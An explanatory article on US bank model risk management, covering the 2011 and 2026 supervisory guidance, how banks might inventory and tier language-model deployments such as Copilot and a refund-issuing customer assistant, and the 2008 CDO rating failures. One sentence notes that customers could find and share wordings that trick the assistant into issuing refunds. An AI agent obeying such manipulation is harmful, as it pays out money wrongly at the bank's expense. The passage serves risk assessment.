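# Bank model risk management and the oversight of deployed language models

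## How banks came to manage the risk of models

Banks use models to decide whom to lend to, what a bond is worth and how much capital to keep against losses. A model is a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates for use in decisions. Model risk management is the set of policies, checks and roles by which a bank finds and limits the harm that can result when those estimates are wrong or used for a purpose they do not suit. In the United States, the practice took its present shape in April 2011 with joint guidance from the Federal Reserve (the central bank) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks. The two agencies replaced that guidance in April 2026 with a version that does not cover generative AI, the technology behind the chatbots and assistants that banks now offer to customers and staff.

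### Two examples: a credit score and value at risk

A credit score is probably the bank model that most people have encountered. Its inputs are facts about a borrower, such as missed payments, outstanding debts and the age of the oldest account. A formula fitted to the records of past borrowers weighs these facts to produce a number, which the lender uses to decide whether to approve the loan. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) divided every model into the same three parts: an input component, a processing component that turns inputs into estimates, and a reporting component that puts the estimates into a form the business can use. It allowed the inputs to be expert judgements, as long as the output was quantitative.

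The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for its examiners, distinguishes how well a model ranks from how well it predicts. Suppose a model sorts borrowers into three groups and forecasts that 1%, 3% and 6% of them will default, but the actual rates are 2%, 6% and 12%. The model has ranked the groups correctly, though each forecast is half the actual rate. The error matters little to a lender that only wants to turn away the riskiest group, but a lender that sets interest rates from the forecasts will charge everyone too little.

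Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated small share of days, such as 1 in 100. Take a portfolio of shares worth $100 million whose daily returns have averaged roughly zero, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1%. If returns follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, only 1 day in 100 brings a return more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average. The one-day VaR is therefore

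2.33 × 1% × $100 million = $2.33 million.

A trading year has about 250 days, so losses should pass $2.33 million on two or three of them. Risk managers check this by backtesting, or comparing a model's past predictions with what then happened. Losses above that amount on fifteen days in a year would be strong evidence of a fault in the model. Banks also set limits on VaR, which are thresholds fixed in advance. Exceeding a limit should trigger a stated response, such as selling part of the portfolio.

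The final figure does not show the assumptions behind it. If markets become more volatile and the true standard deviation rises to 2% while the bank still uses 1%, the model still gives $2.33 million, but losses now exceed that figure on about 12 days in 100, or about 30 a year. Even a correct VaR does not show how large the losses are on the days that exceed it, which could be $2.5 million or $25 million.

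### Model risk and its two sources

Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve and OCC traced it mainly to these two causes. The first is an error in the model, which can enter anywhere from the underlying theory to the choice of data to the computer code. The stale standard deviation in the VaR example is such an error. The second is misuse of a sound model. For example, a credit score that ranks borrowers well but predicts defaults badly causes harm only when someone uses it to set prices.

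Misuse can be deliberate, as when a bank applies an existing model to a new product or market because building another would take a year. It can also happen without anyone deciding to use the model differently, when customers or markets change and no longer match the conditions it was built for. Checks that catch errors tend to miss misuse, because a reviewer can confirm that a model's mathematics is correct without learning that another department has started using its output for a different purpose.

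The agencies also warned in 2011 that models can fail together. Ten models that share one data source or one assumption about house prices offer much less protection than ten independent ones. The agencies said that even good modelling and checking cannot eliminate model risk, so they wanted banks to limit each model's use, monitor its performance and supplement its results with other information.

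### The life of a model and the people around it

Banks organise these checks around the life of a model. In development, the builders of a credit score, for example, write down what the score is for, choose data and a method, and test the result. In validation, reviewers assess whether the model works as intended and where its limits lie. Someone with the authority to refuse then approves the model for particular uses, perhaps with conditions, such as a ceiling on loan size. Once loan officers are using it, the bank monitors whether it still performs as it did in testing and whether today's applicants still resemble the borrowers in the original data. A material change, such as a new variable or a refitted formula, goes back through validation. The last stage is retirement, which requires care because other systems may still be using the old score.

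The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) allows for cases where a bank has an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete. In such cases, the agencies regard it as sound practice to tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and to consider extra controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

Three groups share the work. The first builds, owns and uses the model. The second provides what supervisors call effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. All three qualities matter, since an independent expert whom nobody has to listen to will change very little. The reviewers are a separate group partly because of incentives. The Federal Reserve and OCC observed in 2011 that users are less likely to question a result that works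 to their advantage.

Internal auditors, the remaining group, check whether the validation took place, whether it was rigorous, and whether the bank follows its own policies. Under the 2026 text, they generally do not repeat the validators' work, such as testing whether a credit score predicts default.

### The 2011 guidance

Before the 2011 guidance, the OCC had issued examination guidance on credit scoring in 1997 and a bulletin on model validation in 2000. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the 2011 guidance to banks' growing use of models, which new capital rules had helped to drive. The agencies cited "supervisory and industry experience over the past several years". Those years included the 2008 financial crisis, in which banks took heavy losses on mortgage securities whose risk their models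 had understated. About a year after the guidance was issued, JPMorgan Chase ran up the "London Whale" loss of more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, in which a faulty new VaR model played a part.

The 2011 guidance, which bankers usually call SR 11-7 after the Federal Reserve's covering letter (the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2011-12), extended oversight from validation to the whole life of a model. The agencies wanted banks to state each model's purpose in writing, document its theory and data, and test it during development with extreme inputs as well as ordinary ones. Validation was to have three elements: an evaluation of conceptual soundness (the quality of the design and the evidence for it), ongoing monitoring, and outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with real results and includes backtesting. The same expectations applied to models bought from vendors. Banks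 were to review every model at least once a year, and a bank's board or its delegates were to approve the policies and review them annually.

The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), directed supervisors to take account of each organisation's size, nature and complexity when applying the guidance. In 2017 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) became the third agency to adopt the guidance, though in general only for banks with at least $1 billion in assets.

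Guidance of this kind is not law, so a bank can depart from it without breaking a rule, but in practice this distinction was unclear. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that the 2011 text did not acknowledge that it was unenforceable and tied several of its provisions to "supervisory expectations", so a bank could not be sure how an examiner would treat a departure. Examiners visit banks regularly and can require them to correct practices they find deficient, so few banks would have wanted to argue that the guidance was not binding.

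### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued the replacement guidance on 17 April 2026, as SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13. It kept much of the earlier substance, including effective challenge and the elements of validation, but changed the guidance's scope and force.

The agencies now define a model more narrowly, as a "complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory. This excludes simple arithmetic, such as that found in spreadsheets, and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind it. A VaR model that runs in a spreadsheet would still seem to count, because its core is statistical. The agencies also now define model risk by its adverse financial consequences, whereas in 2011 they had also listed poor decisions and damage to a bank's reputation.

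The agencies describe the new guidance as "most relevant" to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may still apply to a smaller bank if the bank's models are numerous and complex, or if its business goes beyond ordinary community banking.

The most striking change is in the guidance's legal force. The agencies wrote that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They added in a footnote that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. So an examiner should not fault a bank merely because its validation falls short of the guidance, but can act if the model then leads the bank to break lending law. The agencies also dropped the yearly review and replaced the board's specific duties with a general remark about clear roles and accountability. Much of what supervisors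 used to press banks to do is now left to each bank's own policy. Sullivan & Cromwell expect these changes to lighten the burden of compliance, but still advise banks to keep protections that match their risks.

Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance. Generative AI produces new text, images or code. Agentic AI can also take actions, such as issuing a refund. The agencies explain the exclusion only by calling these systems "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI, so it applies to a credit-scoring model that uses machine learning but not to a generative AI assistant that explains the score to a customer.

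Novelty and rapid change would normally suggest higher risk, since the agencies wrote in 2011 that model risk rises with complexity, uncertainty about inputs and assumptions, and breadth of use. The exclusion should therefore not be read as a finding of low risk. The same footnote leaves each bank to decide on controls for excluded systems through its general risk management and governance. Stanley (2026) argued in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks are still obliged to address these risks. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in the trade paper American Banker, emphasized how much bankers would have to work out alone, especially with agentic AI.

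Before 2026, banks had a little more guidance. The OCC's 2021 handbook listed chatbots among banks' uses of AI and noted that AI outputs "are not always quantitative in nature". Under the handbook, a system's controls were to match the risk of the job it did, whether or not it counted as a model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the new guidance, withdrew both the handbook and the 2011 text. The OCC also announced in the bulletin that the agencies planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

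### The OCC examiner framework

Examiners did not wait. By June they were asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report relayed in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, had their own material by September, when their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners, as reported by Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. (Other countries' supervisors have their own rules.)

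The OCC issued the federal counterpart for national banks, Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November 2026. Following an executive order published that October, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for the technologies that federal law had until then called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term therefore covers even a chatbot that answers questions about branch opening hours, whereas researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human abilities.

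The framework sets out sixteen components of control, from defined purpose to internal audit. The OCC considers it more applicable to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance already deals with the rest. It therefore covers much of what the April footnote left open, but it is written for examiners and has little legal weight. The OCC created no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards with it, and does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners are to look at what super intelligence adds to the operational, compliance, credit and other risks that a bank already manages, rather than treat it as a separate category of risk.

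A bank would still be unwise to ignore the OCC's framework. A client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), describes it as a guide to what examiners may consider. The OCC expects to revise the framework regularly.

### What a bank deploys when it deploys a language model

A bank's customer-service assistant might handle a million conversations a month. It is built on a language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and produces text, code or instructions in reply to a prompt. A provider, not the bank, trained the model and supplies it to many organisations. The bank has added standing instructions about tone and forbidden subjects, a store of documents such as the current fee schedule, a connection to account records, and perhaps tools that let the assistant block a lost card or refund a charge. Customers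 can type anything into the assistant.

A deployment is a language model in use for a purpose, together with its prompts, data sources, tools and users. A bank has to oversee the whole deployment because a change to any part can change what customers receive. For example, an out-of-date fee schedule will produce wrong answers even from an excellent language model. According to Morrison Foerster, the records a bank may keep about such a system under the OCC's framework go well beyond the model itself. They include who may call on the system, which data and other systems it can reach, what actions it could take, and when a person should review or suspend it.

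A language model computes a probability for every fragment of text that might come next. The software picks one, often with an element of chance, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. One could argue that the model therefore produces quantitative estimates, but the customer never sees these probabilities, and they describe which words are likely to come next, not whether an answer about overdraft fees is likely to be correct.

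A language model's finished text is much harder to check than a VaR figure. A bank can compare a VaR forecast with each trading day's profit or loss, but it does not find out whether a reply to a customer was true unless the customer complains or somebody reads the transcript. There is also no single correct reply to compare it with. A reply might state the right fee, give the wrong date for it and omit a waiver the customer qualifies for, and two reviewers could reasonably disagree about how serious those errors are. The same question may also get a different reply tomorrow, either by chance or because the provider has updated its model. Morrison Foerster lists both non-determinism and continuously updated third-party models among the reasons for adapting the older checks.

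The assistant's output also takes effect with less human review. A VaR figure goes to a risk manager, who decides what to do about it. The assistant's reply goes straight to the customer, and if the assistant is an agent, a language model that can take actions as well as produce text, it may issue a refund before any employee knows. The bank can check VaR against its stated failure rate of 1 day in 100, but the assistant has no such rate until someone measures it. At a million conversations a month, an error in one conversation per thousand reaches a thousand customers.

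## Listing the systems and ranking them by what could go wrong

A bank can check only the models it knows it has, so model risk management starts with a model inventory, a register of the models the bank is using, is developing or has recently retired. The bank then ranks these models by how much harm a failure could cause and spends most of its effort on those near the top. Both steps are fairly simple when each model has one main purpose, but harder when staff use a single language model for fifty purposes.

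### What a model inventory contains

The 2011 guidance let each business line keep its own list, as long as someone kept one for the whole firm. The OCC's 2021 handbook set out what an entry might record. For a credit score, the entry would name the owner, the users and the current version, and show whether the bank or a vendor built it. It would state the score's purpose, such as approving personal loans of up to $20,000, and any restrictions. It would also list its input sources, the other models that rely on the score, the dates of past and planned validations, known faults, and how long the bank expects the score to remain valid.

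The stated purpose matters most for catching misuse, because a reviewer can compare it with what loan officers actually do. The list of dependent models shows what else will be wrong if the score is wrong. In the 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC describe inventories only as common industry practice. They let each bank decide what to record, as long as it is enough to understand the bank's model risks individually and together.

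Deloitte's *Scaling model risk management to facilitate responsible growth leveraging advanced technology* (2025), a survey of 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa, put the average inventory at 58 models for small banks, 132 for medium-sized banks and 365 for large ones (those with more than €100 billion in assets). These averages leave out the extremes. Six of the roughly 30 large banks each listed more than 1,000 models, and one listed 3,774. Some of the variation comes from how banks count models, since one may treat a whole credit-rating system as a single model while another lists each formula inside it. Large banks record an average of 63 pieces of information per model, so a typical large bank has about 23,000 to keep up to date. About a quarter of the surveyed banks still use Excel as their main tool for managing model risk.

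Banks cannot easily tell whether their inventories are complete. Three-quarters of the banks told Deloitte that theirs held at least 75% of their models, but this can only be an estimate, because a bank cannot count models it has not found. Banks usually look for missing models by asking staff about them. In a US industry association's survey of model risk professionals, ProSight (2026) found that 62% of institutions canvass the whole enterprise for new models every year.

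Such a search can easily miss spreadsheets. Suppose an analyst thinks the credit score rates restaurant workers too highly and builds a sheet that subtracts 15 points from their scores. This is simple arithmetic, which the 2026 definition of a model excludes, so the analyst has no reason to register the sheet. Colleagues copy it, and one of them adds a forecast of restaurant closures. A year later the bank is using the sheet to help decide who gets a loan, and nobody outside the team has asked where the 15 points came from.

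The OCC's handbook treated a list of all quantitative tools as sound practice, with lighter controls for those that were not models. The narrower definition of a model makes such a list more important. The accounting firm KPMG advises banks that remove tools from the model inventory to confirm which other control process will cover them. Many banks seem to have kept models and other tools under one programme. In ProSight's survey, 60% of respondents said their model risk programme also covers non-model tools, up from 38% a year earlier.

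### Ranking by materiality

Under the 2026 guidance, a model's materiality, or how much it matters, depends on its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's business depends on the model's output, which the bank can often measure, for instance by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is a matter of judgement, and models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks are generally more material. The agencies separately consider a model's inherent risk, which comes from complexity, doubtful assumptions and poor data.

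A formula that sets reserves for $10 billion of mortgages deserves far more scrutiny than a machine-learning model that forecasts queues in branches, even though the formula is much simpler. The queue model may have high inherent risk, but a bad forecast only makes some customers wait longer.

Banks usually sort their models into three, four or five tiers, which determine how deeply and how often validators look at each model. In ProSight's survey, most institutions' highest tier included the models that estimate expected credit losses and those used to manage the balance between assets and liabilities. About three in four institutions carry out a full independent validation of top-tier models at least every two years, while about 30% do not validate their lowest-risk models at all. The 2026 guidance supports lighter treatment of models that a bank considers immaterial, for which it may be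 enough to identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it matter more.

Ranking has saved less work than one might expect. A 2024 survey of 100 senior risk leaders by RMA, a bankers' risk management association, found an average of 175 models per bank, split almost evenly among high, moderate and low risk. When about a third of models are high-risk, singling them out does not narrow the work very much. More than half of ProSight's respondents also reviewed every lower tier each year, probably in part because the 2011 guidance had called for annual reviews of all models. A 2026 Risk.net article is titled *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*.

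### One language model with fifty uses

A credit-scoring model has a defined purpose when a bank adds it to its model inventory, but a language model can summarise phone calls, search policy manuals, write code and answer customers under the same licence. A bank with fifty such uses has to decide whether to list the underlying model, each application built on it, or each use.

Listing only the underlying model keeps the inventory short and gives the bank one place to record the provider and version. But the bank then has to enter a purpose like "general", which reviewers can't compare with actual use. All uses of the model also share a single rank. If it is high, the bank must validate the drafting of internal emails as strictly as uses that move money, and if it is low, the uses that move money will get too little validation. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* warns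 that one tier for the whole model may understate the risk of its most consequential uses.

An inventory entry for each application works well for a customer-service assistant that the bank built for one job, but badly for Microsoft Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Excel and Outlook. Employees can keep finding new uses for Copilot. A loan officer who uses it to tidy up letters might start asking it to summarise a borrower's accounts, and then ask whether the borrower looks like a good risk. The bank hasn't bought or installed anything new, so no one has an obvious reason to update the inventory.

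McKinsey recommends ranking each use of a language model separately. This gives the most accurate ranks, but the list could be very long. Risk.net's *Risk Management* page refers to "hundreds if not thousands of new applications", which could exceed the 365 models that an average large bank lists in total. Listing fifty uses of the same language model separately also hides their shared dependence on it. All fifty may change on the same day when the provider updates the model.

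It would probably work best to give each use of a language model its own entry, linked to a shared record for the underlying model. This follows a precedent in the 2011 guidance, under which banks were to list separately any variation of a model that warranted its own validation and cross-reference it to the other variations. The shared record would hold the model's provider, version and known weaknesses, while the entry for each use would hold its owner, prompts, data sources, tools and rank. After a model update, the bank could follow the links to find the affected uses and retest the highest-ranked ones first.

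To keep the number of entries manageable, the bank could group many minor uses under one entry, such as "drafting internal text that an employee reads before sending". A use that affects a customer, a credit decision or a payment would need its own entry. The boundary of each entry therefore matters. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's examiner framework suggests that a bank may document both what a system is designed to do and what it is not, and may link those boundaries in its inventory to the system's owner, origin, autonomy, monitoring and continuity arrangements. In the Copilot case, an entry that excluded judgements about borrowers would at least show the loan officer where the approved use ends.

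### Should banks validate Copilot?

Copilot reached bank employees very quickly. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, a 2026 Risk.net opinion article, says most banks avoided validating it under the 2011 guidance by classifying it as a productivity tool. Of 13 banks Risk.net canvassed, only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated language models by default. The others, including Citi and JP Morgan, decided whether to do so based on the level of risk.

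Opponents of validation argue that it delays generative AI, which they consider too important to adopt late. They also argue that the method does not fit, because a bank cannot backtest Copilot's varying answers as it would a VaR forecast. An unnamed head of AI at a large global bank told Risk.net, "You cannot validate a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model on which others build applications. The opinion article in American Banker argues more mildly that rigid use of the 2011 guidance was slowing even thoughtful deployments. It says regulators were right to remove the guidance but created a risk by putting nothing in its place.

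Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, takes the opposite view. In a March 2026 paper in the *Journal of Operational Risk*, Sharma proposed that banks formally classify both the generative AI system and each application built on it as models, and validate them before deployment. Sharma accepts that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional sense, but wants to bring their particular risks, especially hallucination (confident statements that are false) and opacity, into the process banks already use to record and manage weaknesses. Sharma also wants people to review outputs and staff to work from a library of approved prompts. The proposal draws on testing, but Sharma kept the results confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many problems validation found.

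The two sides are partly talking about different things. A bank cannot test everything Copilot might write, but it can validate one use by giving Copilot 200 credit files to summarise and counting the wrong figures, which is ordinary work for a validation team. Doing the same for email drafting would probably cost more than the errors it prevented. Deciding by risk, as most of the 13 banks do, therefore seems reasonable, but only if the bank knows what its employees use Copilot for. Calling Copilot a productivity tool makes that less likely, because a tool outside the inventory has no stated purpose and no owner who must report a new use.

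The Risk.net article also warned that regulators might later turn voluntary validation into an expectation, as they did in 2011. The OCC's November framework does not set that expectation. According to Morrison Foerster, some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for these systems, and a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to the consequences of each use.

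### How banks list and govern generative AI

Banks have quickly adopted policies on generative AI. In Deloitte's survey of 87 banks, 18% had no such policy in 2025, compared with 58% in 2023. Most (61%) flagged AI and machine-learning models in their inventories, but only 29% thought their framework was fully adequate for governing AI.

McKinsey's survey suggests that the policies leave out a lot. Fewer than 30% of European banks had brought generative and agentic AI into their model risk frameworks, 18% had developed validation standards for generative AI, and 4% had dedicated validation tools. (McKinsey's percentages for generative AI all match fractions of 28, so the sample may have been about that size.) The two surveys are compatible, since a bank's policy can forbid staff from pasting customer data into a chatbot even if the bank has not listed or tested any of its uses of generative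 AI.

Banks are also moving AI systems into separate inventories. In ProSight's 2026 survey, 59% of respondents said their institutions do this, up from 14% the year before. Systems listed separately often don't get the same checks as models, though a separate list would be harmless if they did. For AI systems classified as models, 87% of respondents said validation happens at least sometimes. For those in a separate AI inventory, 42% said it never happens and 38% said it happens only sometimes.

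Some of these systems may be pilots that do not yet need validation, since only 29% of respondents had any AI use in continuous, governed operation. ProSight's published summary also gives no sample size, so the rise from 14% may partly reflect who answered. It is still worth asking any bank with a separate AI inventory who validates the systems in it.

Many banks also lack the records they need to check their inventory. A third of the banks in Risk.net's 2026 benchmarking study, which covered 44 banks according to its *Model Risk* page, keep no logs for generative AI models. WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models* reports that only one, a specialist European lender, records and reviews every prompt and output. Without logs, a bank is unlikely to notice that its loan officers have started asking Copilot about borrowers.

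### Ranking by consequence

Banks usually measure a model's materiality by its financial exposure, which works poorly for language models. A customer-service assistant is not tied to a portfolio, and few of its conversations involve much money, so it could rank near the bottom. It might also be left out of the ranking entirely, since Deloitte found that a significant share of banks with customer-experience and marketing models leave them outside their model risk frameworks.

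In its examiner framework, the OCC suggests that banks may classify systems by the potential consequences of failure or misuse, by "transfer of agency" (how far decisions pass from people to the system) and by the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could pose more risk than a sophisticated model limited to internal drafting. Morrison Foerster's summary adds reversibility, the sensitivity of the data, the scope of the system's permissions and how far other systems depend on it. The list also includes explainability, so the technology still has some effect on the ranking.

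To see how these factors work, suppose the bank is considering three versions of its customer-service assistant, all built on the same language model. One drafts replies for staff to check and send. Another answers customers directly about fees and disputed payments, in a million conversations a month. The third does the same and can also issue refunds of up to $50. On a four-tier scale, with tier 1 the highest, the bank might rank them as follows.

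| Version | Consequence of an error | Reversibility | Autonomy | Human oversight | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts replies for staff | Employee loses time, or misses the error and sends it | High until the reply goes out | None | Employee reads every draft | 3 |
| Answers customers | Customer acts on wrong information | Varies; a missed deadline may be final | Chooses what to tell customers | Staff see a sample, or a complaint | 2 |
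| Answers customers and issues refunds up to $50 | As above, plus money paid or refused wrongly | Low in practice for small payments | Also decides on payments | Staff see most refunds afterwards, if at all | 1 |

Suppose each version makes a mistake in one conversation per thousand. If staff handle a million conversations a month with the drafting version and catch nine in ten of its 1,000 errors, 100 reach customers. The tier 3 rank depends on that checking. If busy employees begin to send drafts unread, the number rises towards 1,000, and the drafting version becomes much like the one that answers customers directly. Few banks would know this had happened, since only one in five uses tools to monitor whether human review of generative AI works, according to WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*.

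When the assistant answers customers directly, all 1,000 errors reach them. The bank can correct a wrong fee with an apology and a credit to the account, but a customer given the wrong deadline for disputing a payment may lose the chance to recover the money and may never find out why. A cautious bank could therefore reasonably put this version in tier 1, or list fees and disputed payments separately and rank each one.

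The $50 cap makes the refund version look safer than it is. If 2% of conversations end in a refund, the assistant makes 20,000 payments a month, worth up to $1 million in total. The error rate may also rise above one in a thousand, because customers who discover a wording that produces a refund can share it. Pursuing thousands of customers to recover $50 from each would hardly be worthwhile for the bank.

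The tier then determines how much testing and review each version needs, as it does for a credit score. The team that owns the drafting version might test a few hundred replies and track how often staff correct them. Before release, independent reviewers would need to validate the version that answers customers. For the refund version, those reviewers would also test the payment function and reassess the system whenever someone proposed raising the $50 cap.

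The framework suggests reassessing a use before deployment and again when it changes materially. The change may not involve the language model. If a call centre manager switches off the step in which employees approve each draft, the assistant immediately moves from tier 3 to tier 2. The bank's procedures need to ensure that the manager knows to report the change to whoever keeps the inventory.

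## Examining a model's design, and what failed in 2008

Once a bank has listed a model and ranked it as important, validators usually start by reviewing its conceptual soundness, meaning the quality of its design. They ask whether the theory behind the model makes sense, whether its assumptions hold, whether the data suit its purpose, and what limits its use should have. Before 2008, rating agencies and banks handled these questions badly for securities backed by American mortgages, and the resulting losses severely damaged some of the world's largest financial firms.

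### Reviewing a credit-default model

Suppose a bank has built a model to estimate the chance that a personal loan applicant will default within a year. The validator might begin with the choice of inputs. Heavy debt relative to income is a sensible predictor, since it leaves a borrower with little money for unexpected expenses such as car repairs. A postcode may predict default just as well in the bank's records, but perhaps only because it is a proxy for race, which a lender may not lawfully use.

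The validator also examines the assumptions in the formula. A simple formula might treat a rise in debt from 10% to 20% of income as being as serious as a rise from 40% to 50%. The validator can check this against past loans, but it is much harder to check the assumption that next year's borrowers will behave like last year's.

The data probably need the closest look. Defaults are rare, which the OCC has described as one of the distinct challenges of validating credit models. At a default rate of 2%, a file of 20,000 past loans contains only 400 defaults. If restaurant workers make up 3% of the borrowers, the model's estimates for them rest on about 12 defaults. The file also leaves out everyone the bank turned down. If it covers five prosperous years, it contains no evidence about how borrowers behave in a recession.

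Testing alone would not reveal the missing recession, because the model would seem to perform very well on loans the developers held back from the same five years. A validator who asks which years the data cover can find the problem quickly, and can then ask for older data or restrict how the bank uses the model. Under the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance, validators also examine the developers' judgements and consider both the quality and the amount of evidence for a design.

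### How risky mortgages became AAA securities

Before the 2008 crisis, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors claims on the borrowers' payments. These mortgage-backed securities came in layers, called tranches. The lowest tranche took the first losses and paid the highest interest, while the top tranche lost money only after losses had wiped out every tranche below it. Rating agencies, chiefly Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), gave top tranches their highest grade, AAA, which investors took to mean almost no risk.

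Banks then pooled middling tranches, often rated BBB, from many of these securities and sold the pool in new tranches as a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. Much of a CDO could receive an AAA rating even though its pool consisted of BBB securities, because a few of those securities could fail without affecting the top tranche. The amount of protection depended on whether the securities would fail separately or together.

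A small example shows how much this matters. Take 100 loans of equal size, each with a 5% chance of default, and assume that a defaulted loan is worth nothing. The lower tranches absorb the first 15 defaults, so the top tranche loses money only if more than 15 loans default. If the defaults are independent, like 100 rolls of a twenty-sided die, the binomial formula gives the chance:

P(more than 15 defaults) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 16 to 100, ≈ 0.004%.

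This is about 1 in 27,000, which looks very safe. But borrowers share an economy, and a recession or a fall in house prices hurts many of them at once. The Gaussian copula is a way of including this in the calculation. A copula is a function that joins separate probabilities, such as the 5% for each loan, into probabilities for the whole pool. "Gaussian" refers to the normal distribution. In the simplest version, the modeller gives each loan a score:

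score = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × e.

Here M is the state of the economy, which is the same for every loan, and e is the borrower's own luck. Both are random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation, ρ, sets how much the economy affects a loan's score. A loan defaults if its score falls below −1.645, which happens 5% of the time whatever the correlation.

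With a correlation of 0.3, each loan has a 2.5% chance of default in an average economy (M = 0), but about a 26% chance in a very bad one (M = −2). Averaged over all states of the economy, the chance of more than 15 defaults is 7.8%. The top tranche is about 2,000 times as likely to lose money as it would be if the loans defaulted independently, even though each loan's overall chance of default is the same.

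The 5% could also be wrong, especially if it comes from prosperous years. The table shows the chance of more than 15 defaults if the true figure is 10%.

| Chance of default for each loan | Independent defaults | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.004% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 22% |

### Assumptions from good years

MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'*, trace the first model of this family in finance to the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek. David Li, whose name the press later attached to the formula, borrowed explicit copula functions from actuarial science. By the time of the crisis, the rating agencies had only partly moved to Li's version and mostly used simpler related models that relied on the same kind of correlation assumption.

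*'A device for being able to book P&L'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) reports that the rating software S&P introduced in November 2001 used a correlation of 0.3 between securities from the same sector, such as two backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit). S&P therefore did not assume independence, and it used the same figure for two companies in the same industry. The agencies had little data from which to estimate correlations between mortgage securities, so they relied largely on judgement.

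The comparison with companies was poor because a BBB mortgage tranche is usually thin. Suppose such a tranche takes the losses on its pool between 5% and 8%. It loses nothing if the pool loses 4%, and everything if the pool loses 10%. When house prices fall across the country and most pools lose 10%, nearly all of these tranches fail together. Now suppose the 100 loans in the example are BBB tranches. With a correlation of 0.3, the chance that more than half of them fail is about 0.15%. If they always fail together, there is a 5% chance that all 100 fail.

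The estimates of default had a similar weakness. MacKenzie and Spears note that because subprime mortgage securities dated only from the 1990s, their records covered a period of almost continuously rising house prices and one fairly mild recession. While prices rise, a borrower who cannot pay can usually sell or refinance, so few loans cause losses. The division of work at the agencies made the problem harder to see. One group rated the mortgage securities, and another then used slightly modified versions of its methods for corporate debt to rate the CDOs built from them.

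Richard Gugliada, a former head of S&P's CDO group, later told a US Senate subcommittee that wrong assumptions about correlation were partly responsible for the inaccurate ratings. The agencies have said they extrapolated those assumptions from historical data. Many bad assumptions are made this way, and a design review should question the extrapolation. By mid-2008, according to Heitfield (2017), AAA mortgage securities issued in 2007 were trading at half their face value.

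### How UBS lost sight of $50 billion

The Swiss bank UBS assembled CDOs and sold most of the tranches, but few investors wanted the safest ones, known as super senior, because they paid so little interest. UBS kept these and held about $50 billion of them by the start of the crisis. It wrote down $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, of which about $21.7 billion was on super senior CDOs, according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008).

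UBS's risk managers relied too heavily on the AAA rating of the bank's super senior holdings. Their value-at-risk model therefore showed almost no risk from these holdings, which dropped out of key internal reports. Most of the business lines had no limit on the face value of such holdings. Senior managers saw only net figures, which excluded any holding that UBS regarded as hedged. Some of these hedges covered losses only up to 2–4% of a holding's value. On a $1 billion holding, that was $20–40 million, yet UBS counted the whole $1 billion as hedged.

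An AAA rating meant something different on a super senior tranche than on a government bond, because losses could quickly wipe out the tranches beneath the super senior one. Internal auditors made this point while analysing losses at a UBS hedge fund business, but investigators found no sign that anyone followed it up. Staff also considered harsher settings for the bank's risk models but rejected them as unrealistic. UBS's own account, as summarised in Risk.net's *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, said that its VaR model and stress tests were based on five years of fairly good growth.

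UBS's mortgage researchers were more sceptical. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that they had given investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", and from early 2007 they were asking whether models could value subprime securities at all. Even they did not expect the AAA tranches to suffer. Better communication with the researchers would have helped, but UBS also needed someone to ask what evidence supported the AAA rating.

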